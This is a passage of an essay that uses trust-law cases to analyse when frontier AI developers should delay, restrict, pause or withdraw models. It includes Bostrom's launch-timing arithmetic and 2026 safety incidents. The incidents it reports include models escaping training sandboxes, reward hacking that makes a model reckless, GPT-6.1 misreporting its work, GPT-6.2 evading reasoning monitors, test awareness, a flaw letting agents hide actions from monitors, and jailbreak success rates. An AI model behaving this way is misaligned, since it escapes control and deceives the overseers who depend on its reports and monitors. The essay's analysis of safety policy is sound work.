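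The Ontario Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that the trustees had broken their duty to keep an even hand. The shares were an authorised investment, the son had created the trust during his lifetime, and its terms gave the trustees an absolute discretion to keep the shares. Under the traditional limits of *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth*, any one of these facts should have prevented a duty to sell.

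Lawyers have doubted the decision for this reason. The judgments never mention *Howe*, and the Law Commission found it hard to see how a general duty of fairness could require a sale if the son had excluded the specific rule based on that duty. The Commission concluded that the result was right in principle but could not be reconciled with the earlier cases. Some commentators think the Supreme Court of Canada implicitly overruled *Re Smith* when it restored the exclusion of land in *Lottman v Stanford*, although the court did not cite *Re Smith*.

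The result seems right on the facts. A discretion to keep the shares does not allow trustees to keep them for one beneficiary's sake, and these trustees took their instructions from the man who stood to gain. It is harder to say how low an income has to be before a trustee must act. Scane contrasts talk of an even hand with giving the duty "a practical bite" when a life tenant complains that the trustee is sacrificing her income for growth.

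For an AI steward, the reason for a delay matters more than its length. The trustees in *Re Smith* kept the mother's income low so that the son's capital would grow, which the Restatement forbids. A steward repeats their mistake by delaying a release only to make later people richer, or by keeping a safe system off the market out of habit. Delaying a release to reduce the risk of catastrophe is different because it protects the capital.

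### Bostrom's case for launching early

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the fullest case for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, while other writers compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might learn to cure disease and reverse ageing.

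His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies. When x is the chance of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

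(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97 per cent is worth taking.

This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raises the average from 40 years to only 60, the largest acceptable risk falls to 33 per cent. The original figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as a year of life now. Later in the paper, Bostrom discounts future years at 3 per cent, so 40 years of life expectancy count as about 18 and 1,400 years as about 33. The threshold in the simple model then falls to about 44 per cent. Both lower figures are still far above any risk society would accept from a new drug or power station.

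Like Jones's cutoffs, the 97 per cent figure does not account for the option of launching later. Bostrom therefore adds a yearly improvement in safety. Waiting reduces the chance that the launch kills everyone, but some people die in the meantime. The table shows the best delay for present people according to his formula, without discounting. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, a 50 per cent risk becomes 45 per cent after one year.

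| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little and it is usually better to launch; if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Even so, if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people who care only about their own life expectancy should wait whenever it is above about 19 per cent, a much more cautious threshold than the 97 per cent figure.

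Bostrom then varies the assumptions. Discounting future years favours a longer delay, because the long lives that success would bring count for less. If life after a successful launch is also much better than life now, people have more reason to hurry. Risk aversion makes them wait somewhat longer. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

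The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. People whose lives are hard have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier. Jones's model, in which poorer people accept more risk, supports the same conclusion. A steward who listens mainly to young and prosperous people could end up like the trustees in *Re Smith*, who followed the wishes of the beneficiary who could wait.

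### What the critics dispute

Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves an analysis that would include future generations to later work. He also says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy, and lists ways a pause could go wrong, for example by driving research into secret military programmes or by becoming permanent.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks these disclaimers are inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". Bostrom can tell critics who call the conclusion reckless that he was only working out what one moral view implies, but policymakers may still take the paper as advice to hurry. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, especially since Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the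 view that the distant future matters enormously.

Bostrom answered similar complaints in an online discussion of the paper. He said that he would not necessarily endorse the restricted view as a complete morality, but that it might be part of a better one. He thought complicated questions were easier to study a piece at a time. He added that governments in practice do much more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future.

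This is a reasonable defence of the research. Someone has to work out what the living stand to lose from delay, and it is useful to calculate that separately from other considerations. But a steward cannot act on that calculation alone, just as a trustee should read a letter from the widow's solicitor carefully and then consider the children too.

Other critics argue that Bostrom has misjudged even the interests of the living, because people care about more than how long and how well they live. Bostrom thinks concern for others roughly cancels out, since some grandparents want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and some young people want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Häggström replies that this covers only concern for people alive today, and that he also cares about future generations.

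This objection matters because even a little concern for future people changes the result a great deal. One reader imagined people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who comes later. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, as in one of the table's cases, purely self-interested people would wait eight months and launch at a risk of about 19 per cent. People willing to make the sacrifice could wait about 11 years, until the risk was about 6 per cent, and would still have about 1,000 years ahead of them on average.

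The averages also do not show who gains. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in a launch. An online critic pointed out that the model would then recommend a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the present 40. No trustee with a duty of impartiality could approve that launch. A gamble in which everyone faced the same odds would be much fairer, but a calculation based on average life expectancy does not distinguish between them.

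Critics also say that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent tyranny, and gives too little weight to other ways of extending life. The paper finds that people should wait longer if medicine reduces mortality without superintelligence, though it does not estimate how likely this is. Bostrom agreed online that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said it had been slow so far.

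The last objection is that a patient normally consents to an operation, but launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who had not agreed to it. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. A majority vote would answer part of this objection by showing that most living people accept the risk. It could not settle the matter between generations, just as the widow's consent to a hazardous loan would not bind her children.

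### Why present people and humanity may want different dates

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, gives a simple condition for the best launch date. It can show how far the interests of people alive now differ from those of humanity as a whole.

Let p be the risk that a launch at a given time ends in catastrophe. Safety research reduces p at a rate s, so after T years it is p₀e^(−sT), where p₀ is the risk today. Waiting also has a yearly hazard h, the chance that some other disaster comes first. The chance of surviving the wait and then the launch is

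e^(−hT) × (1 − p₀e^(−sT)).

If the launch is postponed slightly, the risk of failure falls at the rate s × p. The cost of the extra wait is h × (1 − p), because another disaster takes away only the chance of success that remained. The best moment to launch is when the two are equal:

s × p = h × (1 − p), which gives p = h/(s + h).

Waiting is better while p is above this threshold. The same condition applies to an individual if h is her own yearly risk of death. Bostrom's formula is almost the same when h is the average person's risk, so most of the disagreement comes from whose risk is used for h.

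In an illustrative case, the launch risk is 10 per cent today and falls at a rate of 20 per cent a year, and humanity faces a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of destruction from other causes. Humanity should launch when the risk falls to 0.002/0.202, or about 1 per cent, which takes about 11.6 years. A person with 40 years left on average has a yearly hazard of 2.5 per cent, so her threshold is 0.025/0.225, or about 11 per cent. She would launch at once, because today's risk is already below that threshold.

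| Delay | Chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch | Chance that an average person alive now does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 5 years | 95% | 85% |
| 11.6 years | 97% | 74% |

The delay that is best for humanity reduces the average living person's chance by 16 percentage points. A five-year delay reduces it by only about five points and still gives later generations about four-fifths of the improvement in their chances. A steward who has to treat both groups fairly would have good reason to choose a date between the two extremes. The model can't be used to pick the exact date, because it has no rule for weighing one group's chances against the other's.

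The generations are also less divided than the table suggests. A healthy 20-year-old has a yearly risk of death of about 0.07 per cent. Adding humanity's 0.2 per cent gives a hazard of 0.27 per cent, and on these inputs she would wait about ten years, almost as long as humanity should. A long delay would hurt the old and the sick most.

The model assumes that safety research advances steadily whether or not anyone launches, and that the steward controls the launch date, although a competitor might launch first. It also assumes that every successful launch is equally good and ends all other dangers, and it gives no value to the years people live before the launch. If near-superintelligent systems made the world more dangerous during the wait, h would rise and everyone should launch sooner.

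### Where the comparison with a trust fails

The widow can accept her £3,330.11 three years late because late money is still worth having, so trust law can let the trustee wait and settle the account at the end. But a person who dies while an AI steward waits cannot receive a cure afterwards, and a payment to her family would not replace it. If the steward owes the living something for a delay, it therefore has to provide most of it during the delay.

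That debt is easy to exaggerate. The 170,000 daily deaths are all the deaths in the world, and an earlier launch would prevent only some of them. A new treatment has to pass trials, and hospitals in poor countries may wait years for it. A year's delay would lose 62 million lives only if an earlier launch would have prevented every death that year, which even Bostrom's model does not assume. The loss could still be enormous, since a treatment that prevents just 1 per cent of deaths would save about 620,000 more people if it arrived a year earlier.

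People alive now also have more at stake in the capital than a life tenant does. If the trading company fails, the widow loses only her income and the children only their inheritance. A catastrophic launch would kill people alive now or leave them under a system they could no longer correct. They therefore have their own reasons to want some delay, even if they care nothing for later generations.

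So the two groups often agree. On the illustrative figures, both humanity and the average living person do better by waiting if the launch risk is above 11 per cent, and by launching if it is below 1 per cent. Their interests conflict only between those levels. The steward's earlier estimate of 7.6 per cent, which gave a little weight to a very pessimistic forecast, is in that range. At that risk, the average living person would launch immediately, while humanity would do best to wait about ten years.

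## What would it mean to convert a risky deployment?

When a trustee sells a risky share, the company remains as likely to fail as before. The sale protects the children because any later loss falls on the buyer, whose money is not part of their fund.

A steward of frontier AI cannot protect the beneficiaries by selling the hazardous asset, because everyone is a beneficiary. If a developer sells a dangerous model to another company, a catastrophe would still hurt the same people. If the trustee of the hundred houses sells the firework maker's house with the tenant still in it, he no longer owns a hazardous asset, but his other ninety-nine houses still stand next to a store of explosives. To protect them, he has to get the explosives removed from the street, whoever owns the house.

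A change of owner helps only if the new owner handles the model more safely, and it can make matters worse. Suppose a developer that keeps its model to itself has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster. If it publishes the weights and 1,000 equally careful organisations run their own copies, the chance that at least one causes the disaster is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5 per cent a year. Each organisation that holds the model adds another way for the disaster to happen, unlike shareholders in a risky company, who divide one possible loss between them.

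Converting a deployment therefore has to mean changing the risk itself. The purpose of the trustee's duty suggests four tests of whether a steward has done so:

- It lowers the chance of irreversible loss for everyone, and not only for the developer or its customers.
- It keeps as much of the present benefit as it can. A trustee who sells the shop lease has to reinvest the money so that the widow still has an income.
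- The steward can complete it within a stated time. Otherwise he could always claim to be about to convert.
- Outsiders can check it. A sale leaves a contract and a new investment that the children's solicitor can inspect, but a reduction in risk is invisible unless the steward publishes evidence of it.

A measure that only postpones a release may be sensible, since it gives the steward time to think, but the risk will be the same when the release comes.

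### Narrower tools and vetted users

A steward could replace a general agent with narrower tools. Suppose a hospital uses one agent with internet access to read scans, book appointments and order supplies. Three separate programs, each confined to its own records, could do most of this work. The hospital would lose the saving from having one system handle a job from start to finish, and any uses nobody had built a tool for. But the change would not take long, and an outside engineer could test what each program can access.

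Replacing an agent with narrow tools is the clearest kind of conversion when it works. It fails if the staff connect the tools to one another until they have rebuilt the agent. It also fails if the developer has to train a powerful general model to make the narrow ones, because the hazard then remains in the developer's laboratory, like the research model behind the July breach of Hugging Face.

The steward could instead keep the general system and restrict who may use its most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards at that level even during a model's development. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and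 told the US administration it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Further tests settled the question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer outside the browser. OpenAI classed the model as Critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release. Only a small group of testers would get its advanced hacking abilities at first, and other people defending computer systems would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

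This preserves most of the benefit, because few people want a model to attack a browser. But OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt other users' legitimate work too, including long tasks unrelated to security.

Vetting users reduces only some of the risk. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using the model and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 1 per cent, with 0.6 points from malicious users and 0.4 from the model's own actions. If vetting prevents nine-tenths of the misuse, the total falls to 0.46 per cent. The model's own actions still account for 0.4 points of that, and stricter vetting would not reduce that part.

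OpenAI also published results from tests of the model's own behaviour, based on the July breach. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes Astra as highly aware of when it is being tested, which would make a clean result less reassuring.

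The public version also has to resist people who try to trick it. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59 per cent, chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore adds other safeguards, such as monitors that look across several conversations by the same user.

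Restricting Astra was a partial conversion. The version for ordinary users was safer than an unrestricted one would have been, and those users gave up little. The restriction does worse on the other two tests, because *Path to Astra* sets no date or measurable condition for widening access to the dangerous abilities. OpenAI also has a financial reason to widen access. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The risk can stay low if better safeguards justify each expansion, but if customer demand drives expansion, OpenAI will gradually undo the conversion.

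### Pauses and safety cases

Pausing training prevents harm from that training while the pause lasts. The danger returns when training resumes, unless the developer has changed something in the meantime.

Three pauses in 2026 interrupted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explain the two summer pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers OpenAI's September pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes it in more detail.

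| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for resuming | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | More secure training environments and, for the largest run, more evidence that models behave as intended | The largest run restarted on 28 August; some small runs were still on hold on 1 September |
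| Anthropic, reported 31 August | Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | A monitor that detects escape attempts; for some environments, a review by a person | Most training had resumed by 31 August; some environments were still on hold |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | Repair of the flaws that teams of AI agents found when OpenAI had them try to escape | Training resumed on 1 October with no internet access |

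OpenAI made lasting changes during the August pause. It isolated its training systems more thoroughly and monitored more of what its models did. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed during development at 20 per cent. But a research model reached the internet only 23 days after the largest run restarted. The August measures began a conversion that OpenAI had not finished when it restarted the run. OpenAI said during the pause that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), so the pause postponed the model's release.

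The September pause led to a more fundamental change. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI said it now believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. This is like forbidding the firework maker to keep powder in the house, whereas the August measures were more like fitting better fire doors. Models may learn less about using live websites, but people keep nearly all the benefit of the finished product. Of OpenAI's measures in 2026, this one comes closest to a real conversion, although it covers only the danger during training, since customers can still connect a released model to the internet.

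Outsiders had little chance to check it. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had restarted more than three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

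Anthropic stopped only the riskier environments, so the rest of its training could continue. It also had some evidence that the environments were making its models more dangerous. In an experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating could earn a high score. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its confinement and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models behaved as badly.

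If cheating in training makes a model reckless, repairing the training environments should produce a safer model, whereas better containment only restrains the same model. Anthropic had started these repairs in April, when it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments and fixed those before using them again.

This work should count as conversion, though it is incomplete and outsiders have not confirmed it. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, in a simulation, and says cheating is not the only cause of bad behaviour. It also admits its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. At the end of August it was still planning an independent review with METR.

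A pause "until the model is safe" has no clear end, because nobody has said what would count as safe. A developer can give it one by making a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, the developer might claim that a model cannot reach the internet during training, and list the tests that support the claim. An outsider can then look for the weakest step in the argument. People go without the system's benefits while the developer gathers the evidence. OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before the company's staff use it and again before customers do.

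A safety case depends on its tests, and Anthropic reported in September that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that seen in its own incidents. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test detects the tendency four times out of five and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.04/0.84, or about 5 per cent. If the model recognises the test and behaves well, so that the test detects the tendency only three times in ten, the chance after a pass is still about 15 per cent. The second case is plausible because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

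A developer may also overestimate how well several safeguards work together. If each of three safeguards stops 90 per cent of escape attempts and they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But if one attempt in twenty exploits a flaw that disables two of them, about six in 1,000 get through. The flaw that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitors is a reason to take this risk seriously. A good safety case would have to show that each safeguard works and that they fail independently.

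### Building protection first

Another way to convert a risky deployment is to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in 2002. For example, the firework maker's landlord could build fire walls between the houses before he rents out the workshop.

Giving Astra's hacking abilities to defenders first is a small example of conversion. Suppose attackers will have a similar model in six months that could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If defenders can use Astra now and repair 700 of those flaws by then, attackers will have 300 left. Astra had found two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI was already reporting them to the people who maintain the affected software.

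But a repair protects only the people who install it. While testing its defences during the September pause, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit an error in Brotli, a common program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the error in February, without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Anyone using a released version was therefore still exposed about seven months after the correction.

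*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why such gaps could widen. It argues that AI may compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people still think at the same speed and institutions keep to their timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results. The paper also predicts that AI will speed up simulation-based research more than research that needs slow experiments, so protection that depends on experiments could fall behind unless work on it starts early. One of its proposals is to build AI tools for collective decisions before the rapid change begins.

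Protective technology can reduce risk from every developer's models at once, and people benefit from vaccines and secure software in any case. However, they wait longer for the general system. The approach can fail because many tools help attackers as well as defenders, such as a model that finds security flaws. It also has no natural end, since protection can always be better, and "protection first" could come to mean never releasing anything. A steward could avoid this by naming the protection he is waiting for, such as power grid operators having installed a particular set of repairs. Outsiders could check that, and he could set a date for it.

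### Permanent withdrawal

Permanent withdrawal gives up all of a model's benefits, so a steward with a duty to both generations should consider it only after the alternatives. It is the right choice if no restriction would make the model safe enough. It works only if the developer keeps control of every copy and neither the developer nor a rival soon releases something just as dangerous.

The closest OpenAI came to withdrawing a model in 2026 was deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had scrapped the model because it did not meet the company's safety standards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling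 users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after Moon's report.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 to the public, who lost only a few weeks of benefit. Whether this was a conversion depends on how much safer its successor, GPT-6.2, is. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that the new model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. In some tests, GPT-6.2 was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It was the first model released by OpenAI to meet the company's "High" level for the ability to improve AI.

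GPT-6.2 may still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, since these comparisons are with the version before GPT-6.1, and OpenAI says it gave GPT-6.2 its strongest safeguards so far. But users now have a more capable model that is not clearly better behaved than the one they had in September. The Law Commission notes that under the old rule, a trustee who sold an unauthorised asset and bought another with the proceeds was in breach of trust. On the evidence available by December 2026, shelving GPT-6.1 looks more like a postponement than a conversion.

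Anthropic's treatment of its Mythos models is a better example. In April 2026 the company said it would not release Mythos publicly because of the danger of hacking, as Gizmodo reported. By the end of August, selected partners were using Mythos 5 without safeguards against hacking, while ordinary customers used Claude Fable 5, which had them. This staged release counts as a conversion to the extent that the safeguards hold and the partners are careful.

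### The executor's year

Courts gave trustees with a duty to convert a reasonable time to sell, which they took to be a year, the time an executor traditionally has to settle a dead person's estate. According to the Law Commission, if a trustee had to sell an asset, the court valued it on the first anniversary of the death, because he could reasonably be expected to have sold it by then. If the will let him postpone the sale, the court used the date of death, because no sale date was more likely than another.

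No such year applied to a trust someone created while alive. The Commission considered whether a court could allow a reasonable period in each case, but thought this would create uncertainty.

A fixed year protects both beneficiaries from a rushed sale. Suppose the estate includes a brewery that would fetch £100,000 after a proper search for buyers, but the only person able to pay this week offers £70,000. If the trustee accepts, the children lose £30,000 of capital and the widow loses the income on it. The law also discouraged unconsidered delay. Even a trustee with a power to postpone the sale had to use it consciously and properly, and merely failing to sell did not count as a decision to wait.

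A steward can act too quickly or delay too long. If hospitals depend on an agent, switching it off overnight could kill patients whom a planned replacement would have protected. Ending a pause too early is also a kind of rushed sale. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September gave it enough time to find and repair flaws, but did not give outside reviewers enough time to confirm the repairs before training resumed. A developer that keeps a model on hold without saying what it is waiting for makes the opposite mistake, because it has not decided to postpone in the sense the courts required.

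The executor's year is not a suitable time limit for converting a risky AI deployment, because the danger may be too great to bear for that long. If the trustee takes a year to find a safer tenant, the firework maker has a 2 per cent chance of burning down the street in that time. At the AI Futures Project's suggested limit of 1 per cent a month, the risk over a year would be about 11 per cent. The steward should therefore suspend the most dangerous activity at once and take more time over the rest. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face breach, when it immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, and then examined each project before allowing it to continue.

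The suspension needs a condition for ending it and a review date. Anthropic used conditions in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and required each team to meet strict criteria before returning. Most teams had met them by early summer. By the review date, the steward would have to either finish the conversion or explain publicly why it needs longer. Missing the deadline should not release the model automatically. A trustee who had failed to sell a hazardous loan by the first anniversary still had to sell it, since the loan was no safer than before.

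## When may a steward keep the risky asset, and who checks the decision?

A trustee did not have to sell every lease or risky loan in an estate. The testator could allow him to keep them, and many did. Judges had to decide whether the will gave that permission and whether the trustee had used it.

### Permission to keep an asset

Some wills showed that the testator wanted the life tenant to enjoy the property in its existing form. If the husband wrote that his widow should have whatever income his property produced, selling the shop lease would have defeated his wish, so the trustee had no duty to sell it.

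Judges sometimes inferred such a wish from the rest of the will. In the High Court of Australia's *Michael v. Callil* (1945), Martha Michael's most valuable asset was a wasting one, a right to income from her late husband's estate that brought in about £2,570 a year and would end when their son died. Her will ordered a sale, but it let the trustees postpone the sale and keep her existing investments. It also let them pay three relatives up to £18 a week between them, and the estate had no other substantial income to cover those payments. Five judges held that the trustees could treat all the receipts as income. The Chief Justice disagreed and would have counted them as capital and divided them.

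Other wills gave the trustee a power to postpone the sale. The effect of that power depended on where the duty to sell came from. If the duty came only from *Howe v Earl of Dartmouth*, any power to postpone prevented it from arising. If the will ordered a sale, the duty remained and the power only allowed a delay. Until the sale, the life tenant was limited to a fair yield, unless the testator had meant her to have the actual income.

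In both cases the trustee had to make a decision. The Law Commission cites *Rowlls v Bebb* (1900), a Court of Appeal case, for the rule that failing to sell does not by itself exercise a power to postpone the sale. Suppose the will orders the trustee to sell the shop lease but lets him keep it for the widow's benefit. If he considers the matter and decides to keep the lease, she can have the full £10,000 a year. If he forgets about it, she is entitled to about £3,240 a year and the rest is added to the children's capital.

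Mr Justice Simonds held in *In re Mayo* (1943) that a trust for sale would prevail "unless all three trustees agree in exercising the power to postpone", so one trustee could force a sale against the wishes of the other two. Companies usually do the reverse, keeping a product on the market until somebody decides to withdraw it. A steward who followed *Mayo* would keep a hazardous system running only while everyone responsible for the decision agreed to keep it running.

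### Estate of Janes

*Matter of Estate of Janes*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1997, shows what can happen when a trustee keeps an asset without deciding to. Rodney Janes died in May 1973, survived by his 72-year-old wife. He left $2.5 million in shares, about 71 per cent of it in Eastman Kodak. Two of the trusts in his will were to pay his wife an income for life and then benefit charities.

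A bank managed the estate as co-executor with Mrs Janes, who had no business experience. In August 1973, when Kodak shares traded at about $139, the bank proposed selling 800 of the estate's 13,232 shares to raise cash and holding the rest until the trusts received their money. By March 1978 the price had fallen to about $40.

The bank argued that Kodak had been a "great stock". Justice Dolores Denman (1996), whose decision the Court of Appeals upheld, answered that Kodak was not the only one. She did not hold the bank liable just because the price had fallen. A court must judge a trustee by what he knew or should have known at the time, or as she put it, "the test is prudence, not performance". By the same reasoning, a steward who carelessly releases a dangerous system cannot defend himself by pointing out that nothing went wrong.

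The bank's guidelines allowed a large holding in one company only if staff watched it closely and the beneficiaries gave informed consent. From 1976 staff also had to explain in writing any holding above 20 per cent. On the first form they wrote that nothing was being done. On later forms they wrote that Mrs Janes had told the bank at several meetings to keep the shares, and that letters recording this were on file. Denman found that there had been no such meetings and that the bank had no such letters. Staff had filled in the forms without anyone at the bank weighing the risk.

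Keeping a large holding is not always a breach. In a later case about Kodak shares in three trusts (New York Courts, 2015), the trial judge found the trustee negligent, but the appeal court disagreed (New York Appellate Digest, 2015).

The courts in *Janes* also had to decide what the bank owed. The trial judge calculated that the estate would have had $6,080,269 if the bank had sold 12,087 of the shares on 9 August 1973 for $1,687,647 and put the money into its own diversified fund. Denman instead measured the capital actually lost. She took the value of the shares on the date the bank should have sold them, subtracted what the estate later got for them and the dividends it received, and added compound interest, which reduced the award to $4,065,029. She distinguished an earlier case, *Matter of Rothko*, in which the executors had dealt in the estate's paintings for their own benefit and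 had to pay for the later rise in value as well. A disloyal trustee may therefore owe more than a negligent one.

Over long periods, interest can exceed the original loss. In a dispute over a trust for the Knox family, two experts applied the *Janes* formula and one found no loss. The trial judge, Barbara Howe (2010), in *Matter of HSBC Bank USA N.A*, accepted the other's figures and awarded $21.4 million. This included almost $600,000 for 1,000 Woolworth shares that the bank had sold five months late, for about $4,600 less than they were worth when it should have sold them. The rest of the Woolworth award was 53 years of interest at 9 per cent. New York Courts (2017) record that an appeal court later rejected most of the findings against the bank, but upheld the Woolworth complaint and ordered a new calculation by the same formula.

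None of these calculations would help if humanity did not survive, and they came late even for Mrs Janes, who died in 1986, eleven years before the final judgment. A steward can learn from *Janes* the need to make a real decision, write down the reasons at the time, and keep evidence that somebody else can check.

### Can a mission statement give permission?

A developer might say that its mission gives it a power to retain. If a company exists to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, it presumably has permission to build advanced AI and accept some of the risk.

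*Michael v. Callil* is the best support for this argument. Mrs Michael's plan could not work without the wasting asset, so the judges let the trustees use it. A developer could similarly say that frontier AI can benefit humanity only if someone deploys it.

But the developer usually wrote its own mission. A trustee's power to retain an asset comes from the person who gave the property, and he cannot grant it to himself. Mrs Michael owned the asset that she allowed her trustees to run down, whereas no developer owns humanity's prospects. Her plan also needed that particular asset at that time. A mission to benefit humanity needs advanced AI at some point, but that doesn't mean it needs the current model now.

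Even an explicit wish to keep an asset may not justify keeping it. In *Matter of Dumont*, Judge Edmund Calvaruso (2004) considered a will that expressed a "desire and hope" that the trustee would keep the testator's Kodak shares. The will forbade the trustee to sell merely to diversify, but allowed a sale for some other compelling reason. Calvaruso held that the words of hope did not bind the trustee and that no retention clause could remove the duty to be prudent. In 1997 the trustee, a bank, had asked its lawyers what would count as a compelling reason. They answered promptly, but the bank took no steps to sell. This was a trial judge's ruling, so it does not settle the law.

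A mission statement is therefore better evidence of what a steward should consider than of permission to keep a particular hazard. Even if it did give permission, the steward would still have to use that power consciously. The trustees in *Re Smith* had an absolute discretion to keep their oil shares and still broke their duty.

### The argument from competition

Developers have a more practical argument for keeping the asset, which is that someone less careful may take it on if they give it up. Suppose the trustee of the hundred houses turns the firework maker away, and the owner of a neighbouring house takes him as a tenant and lets him keep his powder in a wooden shed. The street is now in more danger, and the trustee has lost the rent. The trustee would have done better to keep the tenant and build a stone store.

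Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Rivals will go on building the most capable systems whatever the steward does.
2. The steward is more careful than its rivals.
3. By staying at the frontier, it makes the rivals' systems safer, for example because they copy its research or its safeguards.
4. It does not speed up the race so much that this benefit disappears.

If all four are true, the steward may be right to compete. But the test is whether its competing lowers the total risk, so showing that its systems are safer than its rivals' is not enough.

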